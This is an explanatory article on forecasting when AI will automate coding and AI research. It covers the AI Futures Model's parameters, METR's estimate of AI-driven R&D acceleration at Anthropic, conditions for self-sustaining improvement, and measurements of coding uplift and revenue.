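AI moves up this scale by a fixed number of standard deviations for each doubling of effective compute. In the running example, the horizon reaches the AC target in June 2029, and effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If the AC has median taste at that point and gains 0.4 standard deviations per doubling, it reaches the 99.9th percentile, a rough stand-in for SAR, in August 2031. At 0.8 per doubling, it gets there in July 2030. Both dates are probably too late, because automated coding would make effective compute grow faster.

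Better taste could also keep software progress accelerating without any additional compute or coding labour. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. With compute and experiment throughput fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to:

S^m / S^β = S^(m−β)

If m is greater than β, each improvement in software raises taste by more than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement, so progress accelerates until it approaches physical limits. If m is smaller than β, progress slows. In December 2025, 38% of the simulations with Lifland's parameters met the condition for acceleration.

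If β is 0.5, AI would have to gain about 0.8 standard deviations of taste per doubling of effective compute. At that rate, with effective compute growing twelvefold a year, AI's taste would go from the level of the median researcher to the 99.9th percentile in about 13 months.

Nobody has measured m. Lifland cites a survey with 12 responses, which he says to take with "a huge grain of salt". It suggested that a standard deviation of taste is worth about as much near the top of the human range as lower down, but it gives no evidence about AI beyond that range. Kwa pointed out that under the formula, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would be about 50 times as good at finding ideas, and he doubted that anyone knows whether this is true. The full model includes limits that slow the growth of taste at high levels.

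One commenter on the model argued that research taste comes from experience with experiments and goes out of date as the field moves on. If so, AI can't improve its taste much faster than it can run experiments, and a model that holds experiments fixed while taste grows would overstate the acceleration.

Evidence on taste is mixed. In a comparison reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Mythos Preview beat human researchers at 64% of AI research decisions in April 2026, up from 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. But *When AI builds itself* also describes large gaps in Claude's judgement when it has to choose goals. Choosing a good next step in an existing project may require less taste than deciding which project to start.

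### How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

The best evidence on this speed-up comes from Anthropic, which has published its own estimates and let METR examine its internal data. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which METR carried out in partnership with Anthropic. In its system card for that model, which reports test results, Anthropic estimated that capabilities were improving at least 1.5 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.7 times.

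METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. For the assessment, METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 staff members.

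The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, Infobae reports, but calls that figure very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

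Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's own team had some disagreements.

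The doubling could be too high for several reasons. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The period since October 2025 also includes one very large jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the rise in ECI from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon in two months, which would take 11 months at a four-month doubling time. The released models alone are consistent with a single jump and no lasting change of pace. METR's case for continuing acceleration relies partly on three newer models that finished training between July and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes these models as unreleased.

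METR's time-horizon measurements don't show a comparable change. The doubling time was 131 days for models released from 2023 to late 2025, and was reported as 3.6 months, or about 110 days, in the November update. If the pace had doubled, the doubling time would have fallen to about 65 days. The comparison is loose, because the trend covers released models from every company and is fitted partly to older models, so it responds slowly to recent changes. Still, a doubling at Anthropic is not yet evidence that the industry's time horizon is growing twice as fast.

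The finding is also hard to reproduce in Kwa's model. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. With growth in compute unchanged, software progress would have to be about 2.3 times as fast. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, that takes nearly 50 times as much labour, which means automating 98% of research. Even at his highest labour exponent, AI would have to do about 90% of it. But staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, with fully autonomous work contributing less.

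So either the measured doubling overstates the effect of AI, or Kwa gives labour too little weight. AI may also help in ways that his equations leave out, such as by designing experiments that need less compute. In informal polls, staff estimated that they were 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would be without AI. That would be just enough at Kwa's highest labour exponent, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey and for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it.

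### The argument over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

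Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this particular model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts both expected and observed acceleration.

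METR thinks the change may have started earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also said the company's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

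The forecasts differ much more than these interpretations of the threshold do. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident of this.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

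A doubling of pace doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating without more people and chips. In September 2026, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors derived a condition for self-sustaining acceleration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*:

r × ε × k > 1

Here r is the percentage by which software efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. ε is the proportional increase in research effort for each additional ECI point. k is the number of ECI points gained when software efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7).

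They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year, and they set k at 6.5. With these values, the loop sustains itself if one additional ECI point raises research effort by more than 1 / 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise the productivity of Anthropic's research by more than about 15% to meet this threshold.

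Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is at most 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and over roughly that range Anthropic's engineers went from little measurable uplift to reporting a fourfold uplift. A 9% gain per point compounds to a factor of about four over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high.

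A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. Multiplying 9% by 6.5 gives about 0.6, so each software gain leads to a second gain 0.6 times as large, then a third 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 times the original gain. METR's doubling is therefore compatible with a loop that would fade if staff and compute stopped growing.

The conclusion depends heavily on r. The paper also cites an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. If research inputs still grew threefold, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research inputs may be growing faster than that, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

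The gain per ECI point is probably also rising. Anthropic staff reported about twice as large a productivity gain from the newest internal model as they had from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort doubled over five ECI points or fewer, the loop would have reached the 15% threshold. Self-reports of individual productivity can't show that it did, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for experiments.

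A loop that passes the threshold might stay above it only for a while. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that uses 50% of a chip's capacity, where AI can at most double that use. AI may quickly improve the parts of training that are easy to check, until the other parts limit further progress. Progress on tasks useful for AI research could also accelerate without similar gains in the wider economy.

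### Adding the speed-up without counting it twice

A doubling time measured in 2026 already includes some of AI's help with research. Halving it because METR found that the pace had doubled would count part of that help twice. To avoid this, a forecaster can estimate how much the speed-up will grow after the starting date.

In the running example, the doubling time is four months in May 2026. The table shows the example under different assumptions about how AI's help changes that pace from then on.

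| Pace of horizon growth after May 2026 | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | June 2029 |
| Doubles every two years | June 2028 |
| Doubles every year | January 2028 |
| Doubles immediately (partly counted twice) | December 2027 |

METR's estimate of a doubling in about a year matches the third row only if the acceleration continues and carries over to the time horizon. Kwa's midpoint values are much closer to the first row. With those values, software efficiency grows slightly more slowly in 2028 than in January 2026 even with AI's help, because the extra labour doesn't quite offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

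## Running the full model and reading its dates

Growth in compute and staff may slow while AI's help with research increases, so a forecast has to calculate both effects together. The AI Futures Model does this step by step. A single run gives one date for the automated coder (AC), but published forecasts combine many runs and often include the forecaster's own adjustments.

### One run from start to finish

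Running the model requires projected year-by-year paths for the leading company's training compute, experiment compute and research staff. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in training compute and staff to slow. Brendan Halstead, who published his first forecast with the group in August 2026, called the paths somewhat rough. Nobody had updated them since December 2025, and he had since come to expect more spending on AI infrastructure.

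The next step is calibration, which estimates how fast effective compute grew while the time horizon was doubling, and from that how much effective compute AC requires. Until August 2026, the model assumed that AI had not sped up research progress. AI Futures Project dropped this assumption because AI now noticeably speeds up the work, and the old calibration made the predicted date for AC too early.

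In the running example, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Suppose it would have grown only tenfold if humans had worked alone. A forecaster who calibrated to the tenfold figure would conclude that AC needs about 1,300 times the effective compute of May 2026, instead of 2,300 times. Projecting growth at the true twelvefold rate would then date AC nearly three months too early.

The model then moves forward in small time steps, repeating the same calculation at each one:

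1. Find the share of coding tasks that AI can do with the current effective compute.
2. Combine the coding labour of people and AI with experiment compute and research taste to get research effort.
3. Use research effort to raise software efficiency, allowing for the growing difficulty of further gains.
4. Update effective compute and check whether the AI has reached a milestone.

The table shows a simplified run of the model on the running example, in six-month steps. Training compute triples every year until May 2028 and doubles every year after that. People and experiment compute together double research effort every year until May 2028, then multiply it by 1.5 every year. The exponent β, which sets how quickly software gains get harder to find, is 0.5. Each tenfold rise in effective compute lets AI add another 20% to research effort. The 2028 slowdown and the 20% are illustrative. All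 quantities are relative to May 2026.

| Date | Training compute | Research effort without AI's added help | Multiplier from AI's added help | Software efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| November 2026 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.10 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| May 2027 | 3 | 2 | 1.22 | 4.2 | 13 |
| November 2027 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.36 | 9.4 | 49 |
| May 2028 | 9 | 4 | 1.52 | 22 | 196 |
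| November 2028 | 13 | 4.9 | 1.66 | 49 | 624 |
| May 2029 | 18 | 6 | 1.81 | 103 | 1,850 |

Effective compute reaches 2,300 in June 2029, the same month as on the straight line. AC would arrive about four months later without AI's added help, and about three months sooner without the slowdown in compute and staff. These two effects nearly cancel here, but with other values either could be the larger one.

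### From many runs to a median

The forecasters are unsure of some parameter values, so they give each of those parameters a range and run the model many times with values drawn from the ranges. This is called a Monte Carlo simulation. The median date is when half the runs have reached the milestone.

A small version needs nine runs. Suppose each doubling of the horizon in the running example takes 10% less time than the last, the same time, or 5% more, and the target is one work-month, one work-year or ten work-years. The nine combinations reach their targets after 18, 23, 25, 26, 29, 37, 46, 51 and 68 months. The median is 29 months, or October 2028.

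The median parameter values, a constant doubling time and a target of one work-year, give 37 months, or June 2029. This date differs from the median of the runs. Forecasters sometimes also report the mode, the single most likely year.

Dates based on different statistics or different forecasters' parameters are easy to confuse. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland complains that several newspapers compared the mode of the group's old forecast with the date the new model gives when its parameters are set to their medians. The newspapers also presented the new date as Kokotajlo's view, although the website was showing Lifland's parameter values. The two dates therefore differed in both statistic and forecaster, so the gap between them didn't measure how far either man had changed his mind.

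The dates from the nine runs are also lopsided, with the earliest 11 months before the median and the latest 39 months after it. Favourable values can bring the date forward only as far as the present, while unfavourable ones can delay it by decades. A few very late runs would make the average much later but barely change the median.

Slower growth in the inputs stretches the late tail of the forecast further. If AC needed ten times more effective compute than expected, a company whose effective compute grew twelvefold a year would need another 11 months, or another 25 months if growth had slowed to threefold a year by then. AI Futures Project told a reader that evidence of slower progress might make the forecasters less confident about the date, because it would spread the remaining probability over more years.

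The results also depend on how the simulation draws its parameters. Kwa's simpler model draws each one independently, but the AI Futures Model links the parameters for progress in coding with those for progress in research taste.

This affects forecasts of takeoff, the period from automated coding to superintelligence. One measure of takeoff speed is how long each successive doubling of AI's research speed-up would take if only taste improved. These doublings shortened at least as quickly as in the AI 2027 model in 17% of all the December 2025 runs, but in 35% of the runs that reached the superhuman coder (SC) in 2027. An early date from the model therefore goes with a faster expected takeoff than the overall median suggests.

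### The difference between the model and the forecaster

In December 2025, the model with Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030 for AC. His final "all-things-considered" forecast was mid-2032. According to AI Futures Project, he chose the later date mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. The model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, which Lifland suspected was too optimistic, especially if synthetic data could not fully replace other sources.

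He had made the same kind of adjustment in April 2025, when he set his final median for SC at 2030 although the later date from his two methods was December 2028. He later decided that 2030 had been the better estimate. In December he made a smaller adjustment for unknown mistakes because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

His median alone conveys little about his forecast, which is wide and skewed toward later dates. He gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085, while the model's 90% date was 2062. The gap between his median and his 90% date is about ten times as long as the gap between his 10% date and his median.

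Kokotajlo kept the model's median, although his intuition was that AC could not be more than five years away. He widened the distribution in both directions. Halstead thought the August 2026 model was too confident, so he reduced its probability of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from almost 90% to 80%.

Final views are sometimes earlier than the model's dates. In January 2026, Lifland's median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was a year and a half earlier than the model's. He thought the model made takeoff too slow because it left out AI's help with chip design, chip production and automating the wider economy.

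These adjustments are judgements, so the model's detail doesn't make the final date more precise. But stating them separately lets a reader accept the simulation and reject the adjustments, or the other way round.

### How the dates have moved

The table lists medians unless it gives a probability. A dash means that no comparable figure is listed.

| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Model output | Final view |
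|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (AI 2027) | Lifland | SC | August 2027 (horizon method); December 2028 (benchmarks and gaps) | 2030 |
| April 2025 (AI 2027) | Kokotajlo | SC | – | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | AC | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AC | Late 2029 | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | – | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | – | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | AC | 70% by January 2030 | 60% by January 2030 |
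| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | – | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors | SAR | – | Likely in 2027 |

During 2025, Lifland's final median moved from 2030 for SC to mid-2032 for AC. AC is easier to reach, so his date for SC would have moved further.

In April 2026, both forecasters moved their dates earlier. AI Futures Project gives Lifland's previous median as early 2032, slightly earlier than the December post did, so his revision was between a year and a half and two years. New time horizon measurements were one reason for the change, and Kokotajlo also lowered his target horizon. The forecasters moved their dates slightly earlier again in the August update. By then they were also using coding uplift and revenue to estimate what AC requires.

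The November change was much larger. Lifland and colleagues now expect SAR sooner than either Lifland or Kokotajlo expected AC in April, even though SAR is harder to reach. They base this on METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up progress at Anthropic. They calculate that, if the estimate is right, the speed-up is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They published quickly and said the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

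The evidence behind this revision is harder to check than the time horizons behind the April one. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important evidence from their report. thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that the dates should move earlier but puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much slower progress on real work than these forecasts imply.

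A forecaster's median can move by years and still fall within the range they had already given. Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in November, then moved about a year and a half earlier in April 2026. Anyone planning around the latest median alone would have had to change plans more than once in that period.

### Why the first big revision added five years

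In December 2025, the group compared the new model with AI 2027's horizon method, using Lifland's median parameters for both. With a superexponential horizon trend, the older method gave January 2027 for SC and the new model gave December 2031. AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay to SC |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates | 1 year |
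| Less effect from AI's help before SC | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input | 1 year |

The two years for AI's help come partly from the diminishing returns that the older model ignored, and partly from that model's high estimates of how much AI would speed up research while only partway to SC. The bug that titotal's critique revealed caused about half of the error in those estimates, and the choice of method caused the rest.

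Most of the revision therefore came from changing the model rather than from observing slower progress. About 0.6 years of it came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the earlier parameters predicted. The comparison also uses the older model's faster setting, and with an exponential horizon trend instead, the gap was only three and a quarter years.

These changes interact, so the total is more reliable than any single row, which might have been different if the group had made the changes in another order. For instance, adding experiment compute matters more if AI is already supplying a lot of labour, because that labour then has to wait for experiments.

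### The August 2026 changes

The first change is in how a software improvement reaches a finished AI model. Earlier versions multiplied all the training compute a company had used so far by its current software efficiency, so a better training method raised effective compute at once, as if it had upgraded models the company had already trained.

In the revised model, a company has to train with the new method before it benefits. A simple way to write this is:

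dE/dt = T × S

E is effective compute, T is the training compute the company uses per year, and S is software efficiency. A better method raises S, but E rises only as the company uses more compute.

When T and S grow steadily, E still grows at their combined rate. The change matters when software improves suddenly. If software efficiency doubled overnight in the running example, effective compute would also double overnight in the earlier version. Under the new rule, it would take just over three months to reach 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been, and 11 months to reach 1.9 times. AI Futures Project says this makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

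The new rule also helps estimate how much AI progress would slow if a company lost 90% of its compute, which the old rule handled badly. If a forecaster using the old rule cut the company's total training compute tenfold, its predicted capability would drop immediately, even though the company would still have its best model. If the forecaster left the total unchanged, new methods would keep increasing the value of compute used before the cut, so the forecast would show too little slowdown.

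Under the new rule, the company keeps its best model but has a tenth as much compute for training, experiments and AI researchers. Compare it with a company whose compute stops growing but is not cut. Let N be how many times slower the first company progresses, and let r be the factor by which the cut reduces its research effort. With a tenth of the training compute and growth N times slower, the first company needs software 10/N times as efficient to have reached the same capability. This makes its next software gain harder to find, by a factor of (10/N)^β. Therefore:

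N = r × (10/N)^β

Solving for N gives:

N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

Suppose β is 0.5 and a 1% cut in compute lowers research effort by 0.67%, the figure Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI. A tenfold cut in compute then reduces research effort by a factor of 4.7, and N is 6, which means that progress that would have taken one year takes six.

Simulations with the revised AI Futures Model give a similar answer, with a median slowdown of about six times and an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. If the cut comes two years before AC, the median slowdown is about five times. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress. Another important parameter, the effect of experiment compute on software progress, comes from a poll of AI researchers. The true slowdown could be larger than simulated, because some new methods require a company to restart training from scratch.

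The second change is that, from August 2026, all the group's dates assume that AI progress is as fast as technically feasible. Before that, the group had not been clear about whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some of the forecasters assumed no such slowdown.

To estimate when a milestone will actually arrive, a reader has to add their own estimate of how likely a deliberate slowdown is. Halstead gives AC a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030. If a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay AC past that date, the overall chance falls to 42%. The earlier dates in the table of revisions don't all use the same assumption, so the new definition may explain part of the change between April and August.

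### How to read one of these forecasts

1. **Find the milestone and the condition.** Check whether the date is for SC, AC or SAR, and whether it assumes no deliberate slowdown.
2. **Identify the statistic.** It may be a median over many runs, the date at median parameters or the most likely year, and it may include the forecaster's adjustments. Then look at the 10% and 90% dates.
3. **Separate measurements from guesses.** Researchers have measured recent time horizons and their doubling time, though with wide error margins for the newest models. They have estimated past compute, staff and software progress from incomplete data. The doubling-difficulty factor, the horizon that AC requires and future growth in compute and staff are mostly judgements.
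4. **Change the most influential guess first.** In the time-horizon version, this is the doubling-difficulty factor, followed by the present doubling time and the required horizon. Change them together where they depend on each other.
5. **For dates after AC, change the parameter for research taste.** How quickly AI's taste improves is the main reason Lifland and Kokotajlo disagree about takeoff, according to AI Futures Project. In August 2026, Lifland set this parameter at 2.3 and Kokotajlo at 3, on the model's own scale. Lifland had raised his from 2.1 because of an evaluation that was not yet public.
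6. **Ask what caused the latest revision.** New measurements say something about the pace of AI progress. A corrected equation or a new definition can move the date just as far when nothing in the world has changed.

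## Using coding speed-up or revenue in place of the time horizon

In August 2026, AI Futures Project added two ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder (AC) needs. One extrapolates coding uplift at the leading AI companies, and the other extrapolates the leading company's revenue. Neither requires guessing the time horizon an AC needs or the shape of the horizon trend.

AI Futures Project had been looking for an alternative since at least April, when it told readers that a solid uplift trend would be "significantly better than the METR trend". It gives uplift the most weight of the three methods because it thinks the level of uplift that would mark AC is much less uncertain than the corresponding horizon or revenue, and that uplift grows more nearly exponentially with effective compute than the horizon does. The main drawback is that uplift is harder to measure than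 the time horizon. According to a reader of its blog, uplift's weight in Kokotajlo's forecast was listed on the model's website as 49.9%.

### The three-parameter model

An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the group extrapolates uplift minus 1. If this quantity doubles every D months, the time until AC is:

months to AC = D × log2((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

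Subtracting 1 from uplift makes sense under Kwa's formula for automated labour. If uplift is 1 / (1 − f), where f is the automated fraction, then uplift minus 1 is f / (1 − f). When f follows Kwa's S-shaped curve, this ratio grows by the same factor with every doubling of effective compute. In the full AI Futures Model, where AI can reach 100% automation, uplift grows faster as AC gets close.

The table changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time.

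| Inputs | Doublings | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| AC at an uplift of 32 instead of 20 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The forecast date is sensitive to small differences in a low starting uplift. Engineers with an uplift of 1.2 work only 15% faster than those with 1.04, but starting from 1.04 delays the date by almost another year, to April 2030. An error in the uplift that AC requires has less effect, since even doubling U_AC − 1 adds only five months.

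Nobody has observed the uplift at AC, so the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how well AI's work on some tasks makes up for scarce labour on others. The full model produces a median uplift of 32, which Kokotajlo lowered to 20 because the model leaves out the possibility that AI does some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

The running example, with its exponential time horizon and one-year target, reaches AC in June 2029. Kokotajlo's two uplift figures would give the same date if uplift minus 1 doubled every eight months instead of every five.

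### What researchers have measured

The best-controlled evidence on how much AI currently speeds up coding comes from a trial that METR (2026) began in August 2025. It covered 57 open-source developers and more than 800 of their own tasks. The developers described each task before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

Ten of the developers had been in METR's earlier study, from the first half of 2025, in which tasks took 19% longer with AI. This time their tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits' tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). These results correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04.

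METR thinks these speed-up estimates are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably increased the number who did. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

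Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. But both confidence intervals include the possibility of no speed-up, so the trial doesn't firmly establish even that figure. The trial also covered open-source developers using late-2025 tools, while the forecast depends on the uplift at a leading AI company in August 2026.

Epoch AI studied a more relevant group, the 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, the contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2025 and on 8% a year later. The share was 1% in the last quarter of 2025, so nearly all of the increase came in 2026.

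An engineer can't do more than 24 hours of unassisted work in a day, so days estimated above that are a sign of real uplift. But they don't give an average that a forecaster could put into the formula. The judges also disagreed, and their highest estimate for a typical change was 2.5 times their lowest. Epoch AI treats the results as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

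### Why faster work is not equally more valuable

METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half making code changes. Each document or change takes an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for a code change. The original day's work of four documents and four changes then takes six hours, a speed-up of 33%. In a full day with AI, the engineer can write four documents and make eight changes, which would have taken 12 hours without it, a speed-up of 50%.

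The gain in value is between the two, because eight changes are not necessarily worth twice as much as four. If value is the square root of the product of documents and changes, as METR assumes, it rises by 41%.

The gap grows as AI gets better at some tasks than others. In METR's more extreme example, AI speeds up code changes by a factor of five, which speeds up the old work by 67% and the new work by 200%, and raises value by 124%. People start doing tasks that weren't worth their time before. Anthropic found that 8.6% of the tasks its staff gave to Claude Code, its coding agent, were small fixes that people would usually put off.

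When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the gain in value were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question.

People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR also looked closely at seven people in the survey who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

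Estimates based on records of what people did with AI don't rely on memory, but they can still be skewed because people take on different tasks when they have AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated time savings factors of 1.5 to 13 for seven METR technical staff on work they did with Claude Code. It describes these estimates as a soft upper bound on their true uplift.

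### How fast uplift is growing

Kokotajlo's doubling time draws on two surveys of Anthropic's staff. In the September 2025 survey for the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the median uplift was 1.25. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an average uplift of about 4 for Mythos Preview. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew about twelvefold in seven months, doubling about every two months.

Mythos Preview was more capable than the long-term trend predicted for its release date. AI Futures Project corrected for this by replacing the release date with the later date when the trend would have reached the same capability, which lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both thought uplift was growing more slowly.

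The surveys are not comparable, though. Anthropic chose the 2025 respondents from its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, while METR describes the 2026 survey as a Slack poll of 130 people. One result is a median and the other a geometric mean. A larger survey from late 2025 suggests a higher starting point: 132 of Anthropic's staff reported a 50% productivity gain, according to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*. Starting from 1.5 instead of 1.25, over the same corrected period, gives a doubling time of almost five months instead of 3.5. In Kokotajlo's calculation, that difference alone moves AC by nearly six months.

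It is also unclear what the respondents meant by "four times". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about the question or how long people spent on it. If AI were as useful as having all the staff work four times as fast at everything, the post's author would cut his median time to AC from 4 years to about 1.3. He guessed that the actual uplift was 1.55 overall and 1.75 for research engineering.

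A respondent might instead have imagined having four times as many colleagues. By the conversion Lifland used for the superhuman coder, four times as many coders produce only a twofold speed-up. That would be enough to explain the gap between the survey's 4 and Kokotajlo's 2.

AI Futures Project accepts that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this would not affect the doubling time much unless the bias had grown significantly. METR's two examples are a reason to think it has grown. From the first example to the second, the speed-up on new work rises from 50% to 200%, or two doublings, while the gain in value rises from 41% to 124%, or only 1.6 doublings. If staff report the speed-up on their new work, a doubling time of 3.5 months in the surveys could mean that the gain in value doubles about every 4.4 months.

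METR's survey has the advantage that the same people answered identically worded questions about different years. Their median estimates of the gain in value were 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, which gives a doubling time of about seven months. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, AC would then arrive in January 2029. The respondents expected only 2.5 by March 2027, a doubling time of 20 months. They were relying on memory and guesswork, and 37% of them were academics or PhD students, so their answers are weak evidence about leading AI companies. Still, the answers suggest that a doubling time of five months could easily be too short.

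### Extrapolating revenue

For the revenue method, AI Futures Project fits a curve that relates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in ECI. The forecaster guesses what the developer's revenue would be when it first had AC, and the curve gives the corresponding ECI score and effective compute.

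Suppose AC corresponds to 100 times today's revenue. The index would have to rise by 30 points, which would take two years at the current rate of 15 points a year. Linking revenue to capability instead of time lets the model account for slower data-centre growth, or for AI speeding up its own development.

Revenue can also grow for reasons unrelated to capability, such as a company using more of its compute to serve customers or raising its margins. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the group expects growth to slow soon, so it uses a median of five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold, the hundredfold rise in the example takes 31 months, compared with 24 at tenfold.

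Readers of AI Futures Project's blog trusted this method least. One argued that much of the revenue in 2026 comes from trial projects and supplier-financed spending, so revenue could keep rising even if capability does not improve. Revenue could also understate progress, because competition between similar companies could hold it down while their models improve. The level of revenue that would mark AC is also no easier to observe in advance than the time horizon that would mark it.

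### What the agreement is worth

All three methods gave similar dates for AC. Kokotajlo was struck that they agreed "independently", since he had guessed the parameters without working out the dates in his head. The agreement made him slightly more confident in his forecast.

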